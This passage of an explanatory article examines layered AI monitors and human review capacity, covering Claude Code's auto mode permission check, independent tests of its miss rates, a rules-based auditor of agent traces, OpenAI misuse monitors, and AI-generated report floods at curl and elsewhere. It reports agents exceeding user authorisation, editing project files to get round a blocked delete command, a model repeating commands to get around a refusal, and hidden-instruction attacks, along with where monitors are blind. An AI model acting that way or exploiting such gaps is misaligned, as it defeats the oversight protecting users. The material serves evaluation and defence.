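Suppose the invented company leaves its monitor at the original setting, where it flags 9 of the day's 10 harmful sessions and about 1,000 harmless ones. A second model rereads the flagged sessions and passes on 90% of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones. Reviewers receive 8.1 true alarms (9 × 0.9) and 50 false ones (1,000 × 0.05). They can read all 58, and precision rises from 0.9% to 14%. If reviewers recognize 70% of the harmful sessions they read, they catch 5.7 a day, compared with 4.2 at the strict setting without a second model.

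In general, the two stages together have

true positive rate = T₁ × T₂ and false positive rate = F₁ × F₂,

where T₁ and F₁ are the monitor's rates on all sessions, and T₂ and F₂ are the second model's rates on the sessions that the monitor flagged. The combined true positive rate can't exceed T₁, because the second model never sees what the monitor missed.

This arrangement also saves computing. Suppose the fast monitor uses one unit of computing per session and the slow check uses 20. Running the slow check on every session would use 20 units per session. Running the monitor on every session and the slow check only on the 1% it flags would use an average of about 1.2.

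The multiplication gives the wrong result if a company measures F₂ by testing the second model on ordinary traffic. A model that wrongly flags 5% of all harmless sessions will keep 5% of the monitor's false alarms only if the two models make errors independently. They usually don't, because a session that misleads one model is often hard for another. For example, an engineer's unusual but legitimate copy of a customer database looks like theft to any model that has no access to the approval. If the second model kept half of the false alarms, reviewers would receive 508 alarms a day and have time for 180. They would see 2.9 harmful sessions a day, less than half of the 6 they see at the strict setting without a second model.

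Shared mistakes about harmful sessions do less damage in this design than in one where a company raises an alarm if either of two models flags a session. Here, if the second model flagged every harmful session that the monitor flagged, it would keep all 9 instead of 8.1. When either model can raise an alarm, the second adds little if it misses the same harmful sessions as the first, as with two human reviewers.

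### How Claude Code's auto mode checks an action

Auto mode, the blocking check in Claude Code, is a two-stage filter with published error rates for each stage.

Most actions never reach a model. A fixed list exempts tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and text searches, and users can exempt more with their own rules. Auto mode also allows, without a check, edits to files inside the project, which developers can inspect and undo later. It suspends any user rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, because such a rule would exempt the most dangerous commands.

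All other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, go to a fast filter. The filter is a model that reads the user's messages and the agent's actions and answers with one word, yes to block the action or no to let it run. It has instructions to err on the side of blocking.

If the answer is yes, the same model reads the same input again, but this time it reasons step by step before it decides. Only the final instruction differs, so the system can reuse most of the computation from the fast filter. Anthropic published these results in March 2026:

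| Test | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions refused, among 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, among 52 real ones | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempted data thefts missed, among 1,000 synthetic ones | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 52 real actions were "overeager", meaning that the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised.

The reasoning stage kept about 5% of the fast filter's false alarms and 89% of its correct ones. Both stages used the same model and information, so most of the false alarms evidently came from the filter's quick judgments and cautious instructions. More reasoning can correct such mistakes, but not those caused by missing information.

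Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous. Among 100,000 actions, the fast filter alone would flag 93 of the 100 dangerous ones along with about 8,500 harmless ones, for a precision of about 1%. After the reasoning stage, 83 dangerous actions and 400 harmless ones would remain flagged, for a precision of about 17%, but 17 dangerous actions would run, up from 7 with the fast filter alone.

The miss rate is much less certain than the false positive rate. It is based on 9 misses in 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Across that range, precision would stay between 15% and 19%, but the number of dangerous actions that run would vary widely. The sample may also be unrepresentative. Anthropic drew it from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so it leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

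In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the model would treat this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions to fix this, but found no version that did more good than harm.

### Why refusals rarely reach a person

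At a precision of 17%, people who had to review each refusal would spend most of their time on false alarms. The 483 refusals in the example would take 161 hours to review at 20 minutes each. Auto mode avoids most of this work by returning refusals to the agent and consulting the user only after three in a row or twenty in total.

At a false positive rate of 0.4%, an agent would accumulate twenty false refusals in about 5,000 checked actions. Three in a row would happen by chance about once in 16 million tries. They must be more common in practice, because when an agent's legitimate task looks suspicious, its second attempt will probably look suspicious too. The rule still spares people from reviewing isolated mistakes and sends them the sessions in which an agent persists. If no user is present, the system ends the session.

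The number of refusals alone doesn't show whether auto mode is stopping anything dangerous. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto included a refusal, and takes this as evidence that the check is useful. But if Gusto's false positive rate were also 0.4%, about 10% of sessions with 26 checked actions would include a false refusal.

Returning refusals works only if the agent accepts them and looks for a safer method. OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, has a similar check called Auto-review. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of what models do after Auto-review refuses an action. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by repeating a similar command, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

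### More information for the check

Anthropic later reduced the misses by giving the check more information. The safety organisation Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and shared the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then included in the check's input whether a code repository was public or private and whether a command would discard unsaved work. It also added explicit rules about where an agent may send confidential data.

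Apollo retested the check on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The check now caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that the miss rate across both sets of attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The gain on unseen attacks is good evidence that the changes did more than block the examples Apollo had shared. However, Anthropic's account doesn't include a new false positive rate, so some of the improvement may have come from refusing more actions of every kind. The 7% also applies to deliberately malicious attacks, so it can't replace the 17% for overeager agents.

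Auto mode also uses a separate model to scan web pages, files and other results before the agent reads them, and to warn the agent about hidden instructions. The main check never sees those results, so hidden instructions in them can't mislead it directly. In an outside evaluation, none of 720 attacks with hidden instructions succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models with no permission check at all, so there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent.

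### Why an independent test found an 81% miss rate

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests that were deliberately vague about what the agent could touch. The tasks included cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old files. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers compared each one with an answer key. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond the user's authority (likely range 74% to 87%).

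One reason is that edits inside a project are exempt from the model's check. When the usual command for deleting files wasn't available, agents often edited a project file to get the same effect. Such edits made up 37% of all the actions. But they explain only a small part of the result, because auto mode still missed 70% of the out-of-scope actions that did reach the model.

The model also refused 32% of the authorised actions but only 30% of the out-of-scope ones, so its refusals did not help identify which actions were out of scope. *SteerBench-Work* (2026), a different test of permission checks, notes that refusing an authorised action may be the defensible choice when requests are this vague.

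Most of the difference between the 17% and 81% miss rates comes from the kinds of cases tested. A person had recognised each of Anthropic's 52 actions as going too far. Ji and colleagues wrote tasks with unclear limits, and they say their result reflects a different workload and does not contradict Anthropic's. Neither figure is the miss rate for all dangerous actions in ordinary use.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, found out why the tasks were so hard. They ran the same 128 requests through Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a programming agent from the Chinese company Alibaba. Claude Code's checks missed 54% of out-of-scope actions, Codex's missed 93% and Qwen Code's missed 80%. Claude Code's figure is based on only 24 actions, so its true miss rate on these tasks could be from about 35% to 72%.

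In one task, a user asked the agent to delete outdated files from a range of experiments. Under the answer key, the agent could delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't include that limit. When the agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, the check approved the deletion. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions across the three products, 132 broke a rule that wasn't in the request or in anything the agent had read.

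### Different models with the same blind spot

A missing rule affects every model that reads the same request. Yang and colleagues tested nine models on the 143 out-of-scope actions and 84 authorised ones, using the same procedure for each. The models missed between 29% and 87% of the out-of-scope actions, depending on the model and settings. The set-up that best separated the two kinds of action still missed 29% of the out-of-scope ones and refused 30% of the authorised ones.

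Using a stronger model from the same company didn't reliably help either. Codex's check missed 77 of 84 actions with its usual model and 82 with a stronger one. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1 when its check used Claude Opus 5.5, but only because Opus declined all 197 requests that reached the reasoning stage. Claude Code blocks an action when the check gives no answer, so the number of harmless actions it blocked in another test rose from 23 to 134 out of 224.

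The researchers then added the missing rules to the requests and had each product judge the same actions again:

| Product | Missed, original request | Missed, rules stated | Harmless refused, original request | Harmless refused, rules stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Changing a threshold normally reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Here both fell because the models had information that separated the two kinds of action. The improvement is probably larger than users would get in practice, because Yang and colleagues took the rules from the answer key and real users would forget some of them.

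Chance contributed to the errors, along with missing rules. Claude Code's check missed 13 of the 24 out-of-scope actions during the original tasks, but 10 and 16 when the researchers repeated the decisions. Repeating the check on each action might therefore catch a few more of them, though it can't reveal a rule that nobody wrote down.

Even with explicit rules, the models needed to know what each action would affect. A command to cancel a job may contain only a number, and the job's owner appears only in the results of an earlier search. The nine models missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations when they had the rules but not those results, and 4% when they had both. Claude Code's check leaves out such results because they may contain hidden instructions. It also leaves out the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't use them to get an action approved. Anthropic found that including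 both the results and the explanations made its check worse at catching overeager actions, but it ran that test without adding explicit rules.

Stating the rules helped the agents even more than the checks did. When the three products' agents repeated the 128 tasks with the rules in the request, none proposed an out-of-scope action.

### Fixed rules as the first stage

The first check can use fixed rules instead of an AI model. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026) used such rules to choose which of an agent's actions a model should audit. Some rules match a single action, such as a shell command that fits a pattern. Others match a sequence, such as an agent reading sensitive data and later sending something out. When a rule matches, Claude Sonnet 5.5 reads the agent's recent record and judges the action before it runs. The system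 flags the run after one verdict of "malicious" or three of "suspicious", then blocks the action and shuts down the agent.

A language model wrote the rules and the auditor's instructions, and revised them over five rounds using examples of its mistakes. The researchers then replayed 149 recorded runs, 81 of them harmful, from a public benchmark of office tasks.

| | Every action audited | Rules choose what to audit |
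|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs flagged | 81.5% | 72.8% |
| Harmless runs flagged | 11.8% | 5.9% |
| Audits per run | 8.15 | 2.33 |

The rules cut the number of audits by 71% and halved the false positive rate, but the system flagged seven fewer harmful runs than full auditing. Full auditing caught ten harmful runs that the rules-based system missed. In five of those, no rule matched the relevant action. Two of these actions were clicks in a web browser, which the benchmark recorded by number, so the rules couldn't distinguish one button from another. In the other five, the auditor saw the relevant actions but rated them too leniently.

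Auditing every action also gives each run, harmless or harmful, more chances to collect three suspicious verdicts. When only malicious verdicts were counted, full auditing flagged 61.7% of harmful runs and the rules-based system flagged 63.0%. The lost detections therefore came more from how the system added up weak suspicions than from the rules keeping obvious harm from reaching the auditor.

The false positive rates are based on only 68 harmless runs, of which 8 and 4 were flagged, so the true rate for the rules-based system could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 14%. On a separate set of 33 harmless runs, the same system flagged 24.2%. The researchers also left out runs that the benchmark's two labelling methods had classified differently, and these were probably among the hardest to judge.

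Anthropic's safeguards rejected 15 of the 347 audit requests, and Zhang and colleagues counted each rejection as an alarm. One rejected request involved a task that asked for screenshots to be taken "silently" every few seconds, and it was no longer rejected when the researchers removed that word. Of the 59 harmful runs that the rules-based system flagged, 14 counted only because the audit request was rejected. Without those 14, the system's detection rate could be as low as 55.6%.

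At the invented company, a false positive rate of 5.9% would mean about 5,900 false alarms a day and 7 true ones, a precision of 0.12%. Reading them all would take 328 reviewers. The company's 10 reviewers could read 3% of the alarms and would see a harmful session about once every four or five days. For them to read every alarm, the false positive rate would have to be about 35 times lower. If the system shut down flagged sessions without review, it would stop about 5,900 harmless sessions a day, whereas auto mode would usually let the agent try again.

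The rules still reduce computing. In two simulations of several agents working together, Zhang and colleagues cut the amount of text the auditor processed by more than 80% and still flagged all 20 attacks, with no false alarms in 20 harmless runs. Most of the saving came from the harmless runs, which seldom matched a rule. A company whose traffic is almost all harmless could therefore see a larger saving than in these simulations, though the harmless runs included few of the sensitive but legitimate operations that cause false alarms.

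### Misuse monitors at AI companies

OpenAI uses layered filters to look for customers who misuse its models. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety document published with the model, describes a monitor for biological weapons. A fast classifier first checks whether a message is about biology. If it is, a reasoning model checks whether the content is dangerous and can block it. Automated systems and human experts then look for accounts to ban. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the same design for cyberattacks.

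| Monitor | Topic classifier | Reasoning model, on difficult cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, biology | Finds 96%, precision 74% | Finds 84%, precision 65% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, users' requests | Finds over 90%, precision not given | Finds 78%, precision 37% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, the model's responses | Finds over 90%, precision not given | Finds 89%, precision 24% |

If the topic classifier in the cyber monitor missed a tenth of dangerous responses, and the missed responses were no harder for the reasoning model to identify than the rest, the two stages together would find about 80%. The real figure could be higher, because a dangerous response may be more obviously about hacking than the average message on computer security. OpenAI tested the stages on different material, so nobody can calculate the combined rate from the published numbers.

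The precision figures can't be carried over to real traffic either. OpenAI filled the reasoning model's test with borderline cases and attacks that an earlier version had missed, and didn't report in the card what share of the examples were harmful. If 10% of the test responses were harmful, a precision of 24% would imply that the model flagged 31% of the harmless ones. If 5% were harmful, it would imply 15%. The false positive rate is presumably far lower on ordinary traffic, most of which is easy to clear. The published figures are compatible with a rate of either 0.1% or 0.001%, which would mean 100,000 or 1,000 false alarms a day for a service with 100 million daily messages.

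Sessions that the cyber monitor flags go through further automated analysis, and people review only "certain high risk cases". In its March 2026 card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI says the automated analysis starts when an account passes a threshold number of flags. Waiting for repeated flags should raise precision, as it did among the invented company's users the monitor flagged twice.

The safeguards section of the GPT-5.3-Codex card does not include the number of alarms, the share that reaches a human reviewer or the review time. The corresponding section for GPT-5.4 Thinking omits these figures as well as the monitor's precision and detection rate. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether reviewers keep up with the alarms. More is public about how the companies monitor their own agents, including how many transcripts Anthropic's researchers read each week.

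OpenAI has taken some steps to stop its layers from failing together. It trained its classifiers separately from GPT-6 Astra's refusals of dangerous biology requests, which OpenAI says it did "to decorrelate our safeguards". For GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that check the model's internal activity for cyber misuse. Wording that misleads a model reading the text might not mislead these classifiers, because they use different evidence. Neither document reports how often the layers miss the same cases, which would show whether these steps worked.

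With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also began monitoring customers' agents for unauthorised actions, using a system modelled on its internal one. Inside the company, alarms go to staff who can stop the work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that its safeguards could mistakenly slow, pause or stop customers' work, including long tasks unrelated to security. OpenAI may sometimes ask users to review what the safeguards flagged, a job that Anthropic's paid testers did badly when a dangerous command appeared among routine ones.

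## When AI produces more work than people can review

Stricter thresholds and second models help reviewers by removing false alarms. They help less when most alarms are correct, because a correct alarm usually takes longer to deal with than a false one. Suppose the invented company's reviewers need 20 minutes to dismiss a false alarm, but three hours to investigate a real one and repair the damage. With their 60 hours a day, they can handle 100 alarms if 10% are correct, but only 36 if 50% are. In the second case they resolve 18 real cases a day instead of 10, but if 100 alarms still arrive each day, the queue grows by 64 a day.

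AI can raise both the number of cases and the share that are correct, as free software maintainers experienced in 2026.

### How curl's security reports changed

curl is a free program and library for transferring data over the internet, with an estimated 30 billion installations. Daniel Stenberg leads the small team that maintains it. When someone reports a security flaw, the team has to work out whether the report is right, whether the flaw is a vulnerability (one that an attacker could exploit) or an ordinary bug, and how serious it is.

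curl used to pay people who found vulnerabilities, an arrangement known as a bug bounty. During 2025 the project received more and more AI-written reports about flaws that didn't exist. AI was already useful to the project as well. Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, reports on a talk in which Stenberg said that AI tools sometimes found flaws other tools had missed. But the junk took up so much time that curl stopped paying at the end of January 2026. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the project's explanation that paying for reports had created "too strong incentives" to invent problems.

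The project also moved its reports from HackerOne, a website for handling vulnerability reports, to GitHub. Stenberg (2026) called the move a mistake in *curl security moves again*, and HackerOne became the official channel again on March 1, still without rewards.

By late April the junk reports had almost stopped. According to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of a post by Stenberg, the share of reports that the team confirmed as vulnerabilities had returned to about 15% or 16%, but the number of reports had doubled again. Nearly all of them showed signs of AI help. Ending the bounty probably removed some of the junk, but it can't explain why the good reports multiplied. Better AI models are the more likely cause, because people from dozens of other projects, including the Linux kernel and Firefox, described the same trend in an informal poll.

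In May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the rate in 2024 and twice the rate in 2025. Willison (2026), in *The pressure*, quotes Stenberg as saying he was working more than ever, so much that his wife had raised concerns.

At seven reports a week, a 15% confirmation rate means about one new vulnerability a week. At the 2024 reporting rate, the same percentage would have produced roughly one a month. The actual number was higher. In April, Stenberg thought curl might publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026, but by November the team had confirmed 81. Each one needs a fix and a public advisory that describes the flaw and lists the affected versions.

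Before November, the team judged that about 43% of the year's reports described "just a bug" rather than a vulnerability. Together with the confirmed vulnerabilities, well over half the reports pointed to a real fault.

### Forty-five reports in one email

In late October curl joined OSS Scanner, a service in which Anthropic searches important free software for vulnerabilities. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes the first email, which arrived on November 5 and listed 45 vulnerabilities along with 23 ordinary bugs. Over the following days the team reached an initial verdict on each of the 45:

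| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last report recommended a change that would have introduced the very vulnerability it warned about.

The scanner's precision was 11% counting only vulnerabilities and 91% counting any real fault. The team had recently raised its standard for calling something a vulnerability, so it might have accepted a few more of these reports earlier in the year.

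A project that wants good software can't treat the 36 bugs as false alarms, but fixing them takes time from other work. curl fixed 302 bugs in the 70 days before its early September release, or about 4.3 a day. At that pace, the 41 real faults in Anthropic's email would take more than nine days to fix. Eleven of the 41 were still waiting when Stenberg wrote about the scan. He considers many such faults theoretical because no user had ever run into them, and he may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

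Two smaller searches had similar results. The blogger Tsai quotes Stenberg on an earlier scan in which an Anthropic model reported five vulnerabilities. The team confirmed one, judged three to be false and classed one as an ordinary bug. In June, an engineer from the security company Trail of Bits spent a week on curl's code in a project with OpenAI and listed 22 issues. A few days later, the curl team was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*.

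Curl can't safely ignore AI scanners, however, because Anthropic's scanner also led to the discovery of curl's first high-severity vulnerability since 2023. When a user uploaded data to a malicious server, the server could in principle run its own code on the user's computer. Stenberg thinks an attack would rarely succeed and would most likely cause a crash. Even so, the team brought its October release forward by a few weeks to fix the flaw, along with 21 less serious vulnerabilities.

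There is less evidence that confirmed vulnerabilities, as opposed to ordinary bugs, are piling up unfixed at curl. The number waiting for publication rose from 13 to 18 in one week in June, but curl announces vulnerabilities together with a new release, so the number grows between releases even if the team writes every fix promptly. Clearer evidence of the shortage of time is that maintainers left feature requests and parts of the code alone for months because security reports took priority.

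### Code changes that nobody commented on

A well-funded software company ran into the same limit as volunteers, who can't easily hire help. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer asked them in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of code changes they completed. The company didn't limit spending on AI tools. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 changes a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The company labeled about 90% of the changes as written by AI.

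The company's total number of changes grew 3.1-fold because it also had more developers. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The table gives approximate figures, applying He and colleagues' percentages to every 100 changes in early 2025.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes submitted | 100 | 310 |
| An AI reviewer checked the change | 19 | 260 |
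| At least one person reviewed it | 89 | 211 |
| A human reviewer wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more changes than before, and the number they commented on rose by about two thirds. But the number of changes that no person reviewed grew ninefold. Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without comments. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

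A silent approval doesn't prove that the reviewer was careless, since a good change may need no comment. But AI-written changes were also larger, with a median of 66 changed lines against 41 for the others, and reviewers with twice the load probably didn't read them as closely as before. AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to completion, after adjusting for author, month and size. The queue formula predicts longer waits as the load on reviewers approaches their capacity.

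Public code shows a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for changes with a trace of it. The gap disappeared when the study weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for much of it. Among contributors the study calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before the study could detect any AI use, so some of them evidently worked with little review before AI wrote any of their code.

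*On Autopilot?* (2026), another study of open-source projects, found that most changes co-written by a person and an AI closed without an explicit review. Changes from people with little previous involvement in the code got through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, though projects would normally want newcomers' changes to get more scrutiny.

### What a steady revert rate can show

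At He and colleagues' company, the share of changes that reversed an earlier one (reverts) fell slightly as human review declined. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix within two weeks than with a new feature. Both measures should have risen if the extra code had been full of obvious faults, so He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly.

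The revert rate is poor evidence about rare, serious faults. Suppose developers revert 2% of changes, and the share of changes that contain a dangerous security hole rises from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. Even if developers found and reverted every one of those changes, the revert rate would rise only from 2.00% to 2.02%, too little to notice. If the number of changes also tripled, the company would introduce about nine times as many dangerous holes.

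In practice, developers wouldn't find them all. They revert a change when something visibly breaks, but a program with a security hole can still work normally for ordinary users. Problems with the most recent changes in the study had also had little time to appear. When someone finds a hole, they may repair it with a new change instead of reverting the old one. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss undiscovered defects, incidents and code that becomes harder to maintain.

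The company could learn what its reviewers were missing by planting faults before review and removing them afterwards, or by having experts reread a random sample of the changes approved without comment. But the experts would have to read about 10,000 of these changes and find no serious faults to show with 95% confidence that such faults were rarer than 3 in 10,000.

### Tips to child-protection investigators

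Police officers who receive evidence of child sexual abuse have much less freedom to turn work away than the people in the first two cases. When American technology companies detect such material, they must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes the reports, known as CyberTips, to the police. TechStory, citing NCMEC data, reports that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, sent 13.8 million of the 20.5 million tips in 2024.

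The best public evidence about the quality of these tips comes from New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta. The First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment* (2026) relies on testimony from Jonathan Talley, who commands the state's unit for internet crimes against children. Talley said most of Meta's tips were "junk" that officers could not act on. About 75%, a higher share than for any other platform, also required a warrant before officers could look at the contents, because nobody at Meta had looked at them first.

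When a tip needs a warrant, officers have to apply for one whether the material turns out to be a crime or a harmless family photo. Meta therefore saves its own reviewer's time but takes up an officer's and a judge's. An expert testified that New Mexico's police lacked the resources to investigate all the tips they received. Reviewing more material takes more hours, and it can also add to the burnout that Talley described among officers, who often have to look at images of abuse.

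Meta argued, in essence, that the shortage of police resources was a separate cause of exploitation on its platforms. The court disagreed and wrote that Meta "cannot outsource the consequences" of problems on its platforms. Digital Watch's *Meta AI flood of unusable abuse tips overwhelms US investigators* reports that Meta also rejects the claim that it puts profit first, and cites its cooperation with police and fast responses to emergency requests. Meta has said it will appeal, according to PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*.

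The judgment is strong evidence that unreviewed tips burden the police, but weaker evidence that AI made the tips worse. Talley's estimate is one commander's experience in one state, and the judgment doesn't compare the share of junk before and after Meta automated its reporting. The Report Act also widened what companies must report, and the number of AI-generated alerts has doubled since 2024, particularly after that change, according to officers whose complaints Digital Watch relays. A company that faces penalties for not reporting has a reason to send doubtful cases however it finds them. Encryption may also have reduced the evidence in each tip. Salvatore (2026), in *Meta's Exploitation Reporting Needs Work, NM Judge Told*, reports that a child-protection executive blamed both encrypted messages and "ongoing quality issues" with Meta's reports.

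The court ordered Meta to have a person check every report of new abuse material posted by or shared with users in New Mexico before it goes to NCMEC. The order also requires Meta to raise its detection rate for such material by at least 5% over five years, so Meta can't reduce its reviewers' work by detecting less. Hurried reviewers could still dismiss real cases, and neither requirement measures how often that happens.

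### Ways of limiting the work

When the work exceeds the time available, some of it will go undone, and a rule can decide which part. The rules in use or under discussion put the cost on different people:

| Rule | Who bears the cost | What reviewers may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on submissions per person | Prolific submitters, including honest ones | Good cases above the limit |
| Proof, such as a working reproduction | Submitters | Real faults that are hard to trigger on demand |
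| Deposit or minimum reputation | Newcomers and people with little money | A stranger's first important report |
| Automatic closure | Users, if the problem is real | Anything that arrives while reports are closed |
| Higher bar for seriousness | People affected by minor faults | Serious faults that look minor |
| More reviewers | Whoever pays them | Whatever the new reviewers overlook |

The website arXiv, where researchers post papers before publication, chose the first option. On October 1, 2026, it limited each submitter to two papers a month. It explained in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years to 40,363. Times Higher Education reported that submissions still rose to 42,152 in October. The limit may have slowed the increase, but it can do little about growth in the number of people who submit.

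It would have more effect on a single large source. Under arXiv's rule, Anthropic would have needed almost two years to send curl its 45 reports. That would delay reports of some real vulnerabilities, but it would also give Anthropic a strong reason to rank its findings and send the most serious first, doing some of the sorting that curl's maintainers do now.

Proof of a flaw used to be a good filter because it took skill and effort to produce. Stenberg says that writing a program to demonstrate a flaw was once a really complicated part of a reporter's work, but now takes "a prompt or two". Such a program is still useful because maintainers can run it instead of arguing about whether the flaw exists, but it can't show that the flaw matters. Anthropic's 45 reports came with programs that reproduced the problems, yet 36 of the reports were about ordinary bugs.

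curl removed a reward instead of charging a fee. A refundable deposit would work in a similar way, but with a stronger effect on people who send many poor reports. If the deposit were $20 and the project returned it only for confirmed vulnerabilities, a reporter with a 15% success rate would lose an average of $17 a report. A company with a large scanning budget would barely notice, while a student might not report at all. People who reported ordinary bugs in good faith would lose their money too. The project would also still have to read every report to decide whether to return the deposit, so it would save time only on reports that people decided not to send.

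curl tried the most drastic rule when it accepted no vulnerability reports for the whole of July 2026. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, and related posts, describes the maintainers' relief. They took time off, reviewed new features and improved the documentation. Stenberg had heard of no resulting attacks when the month ended, but acknowledged that it was too early to know. The closure seems to have postponed some of the work. The release in early September fixed nine vulnerabilities in curl itself after 70 days, and the next one fixed 22 after only six weeks. The rising number of AI searches could also explain that jump.

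A permanent closure would be far riskier, because the curl team would no longer hear about flaws like the one that let a server run code. The team also considered dismissing every low-severity report, but decided against it because researchers can appeal to the international system that catalogues vulnerabilities, which may then list the flaw without the team's agreement. Instead, the team now more often refuses to call a fault a vulnerability if it is very unlikely to harm anyone.

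Since October 26, curl has also asked people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Stenberg doesn't expect this to reduce the work per report, only to spread it among more people. More than 90% of recent submissions were below high severity, so most of the work can be done in public. Attackers can read the reports too, which gives them somewhat longer to exploit a flaw before users receive the fix.

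Hiring more reviewers would avoid many of these losses, but the people who benefit don't always pay. During the July closure, curl promised to keep supporting its paying customers, and Stenberg thought this might persuade worried companies to sign up, but none did. The companies that search for flaws could do more of the work by sending finished fixes with their reports. Anthropic included suggested fixes for several of its 45 findings. A few were almost exactly right, but more often someone at curl had to work through a long report and write the fix.
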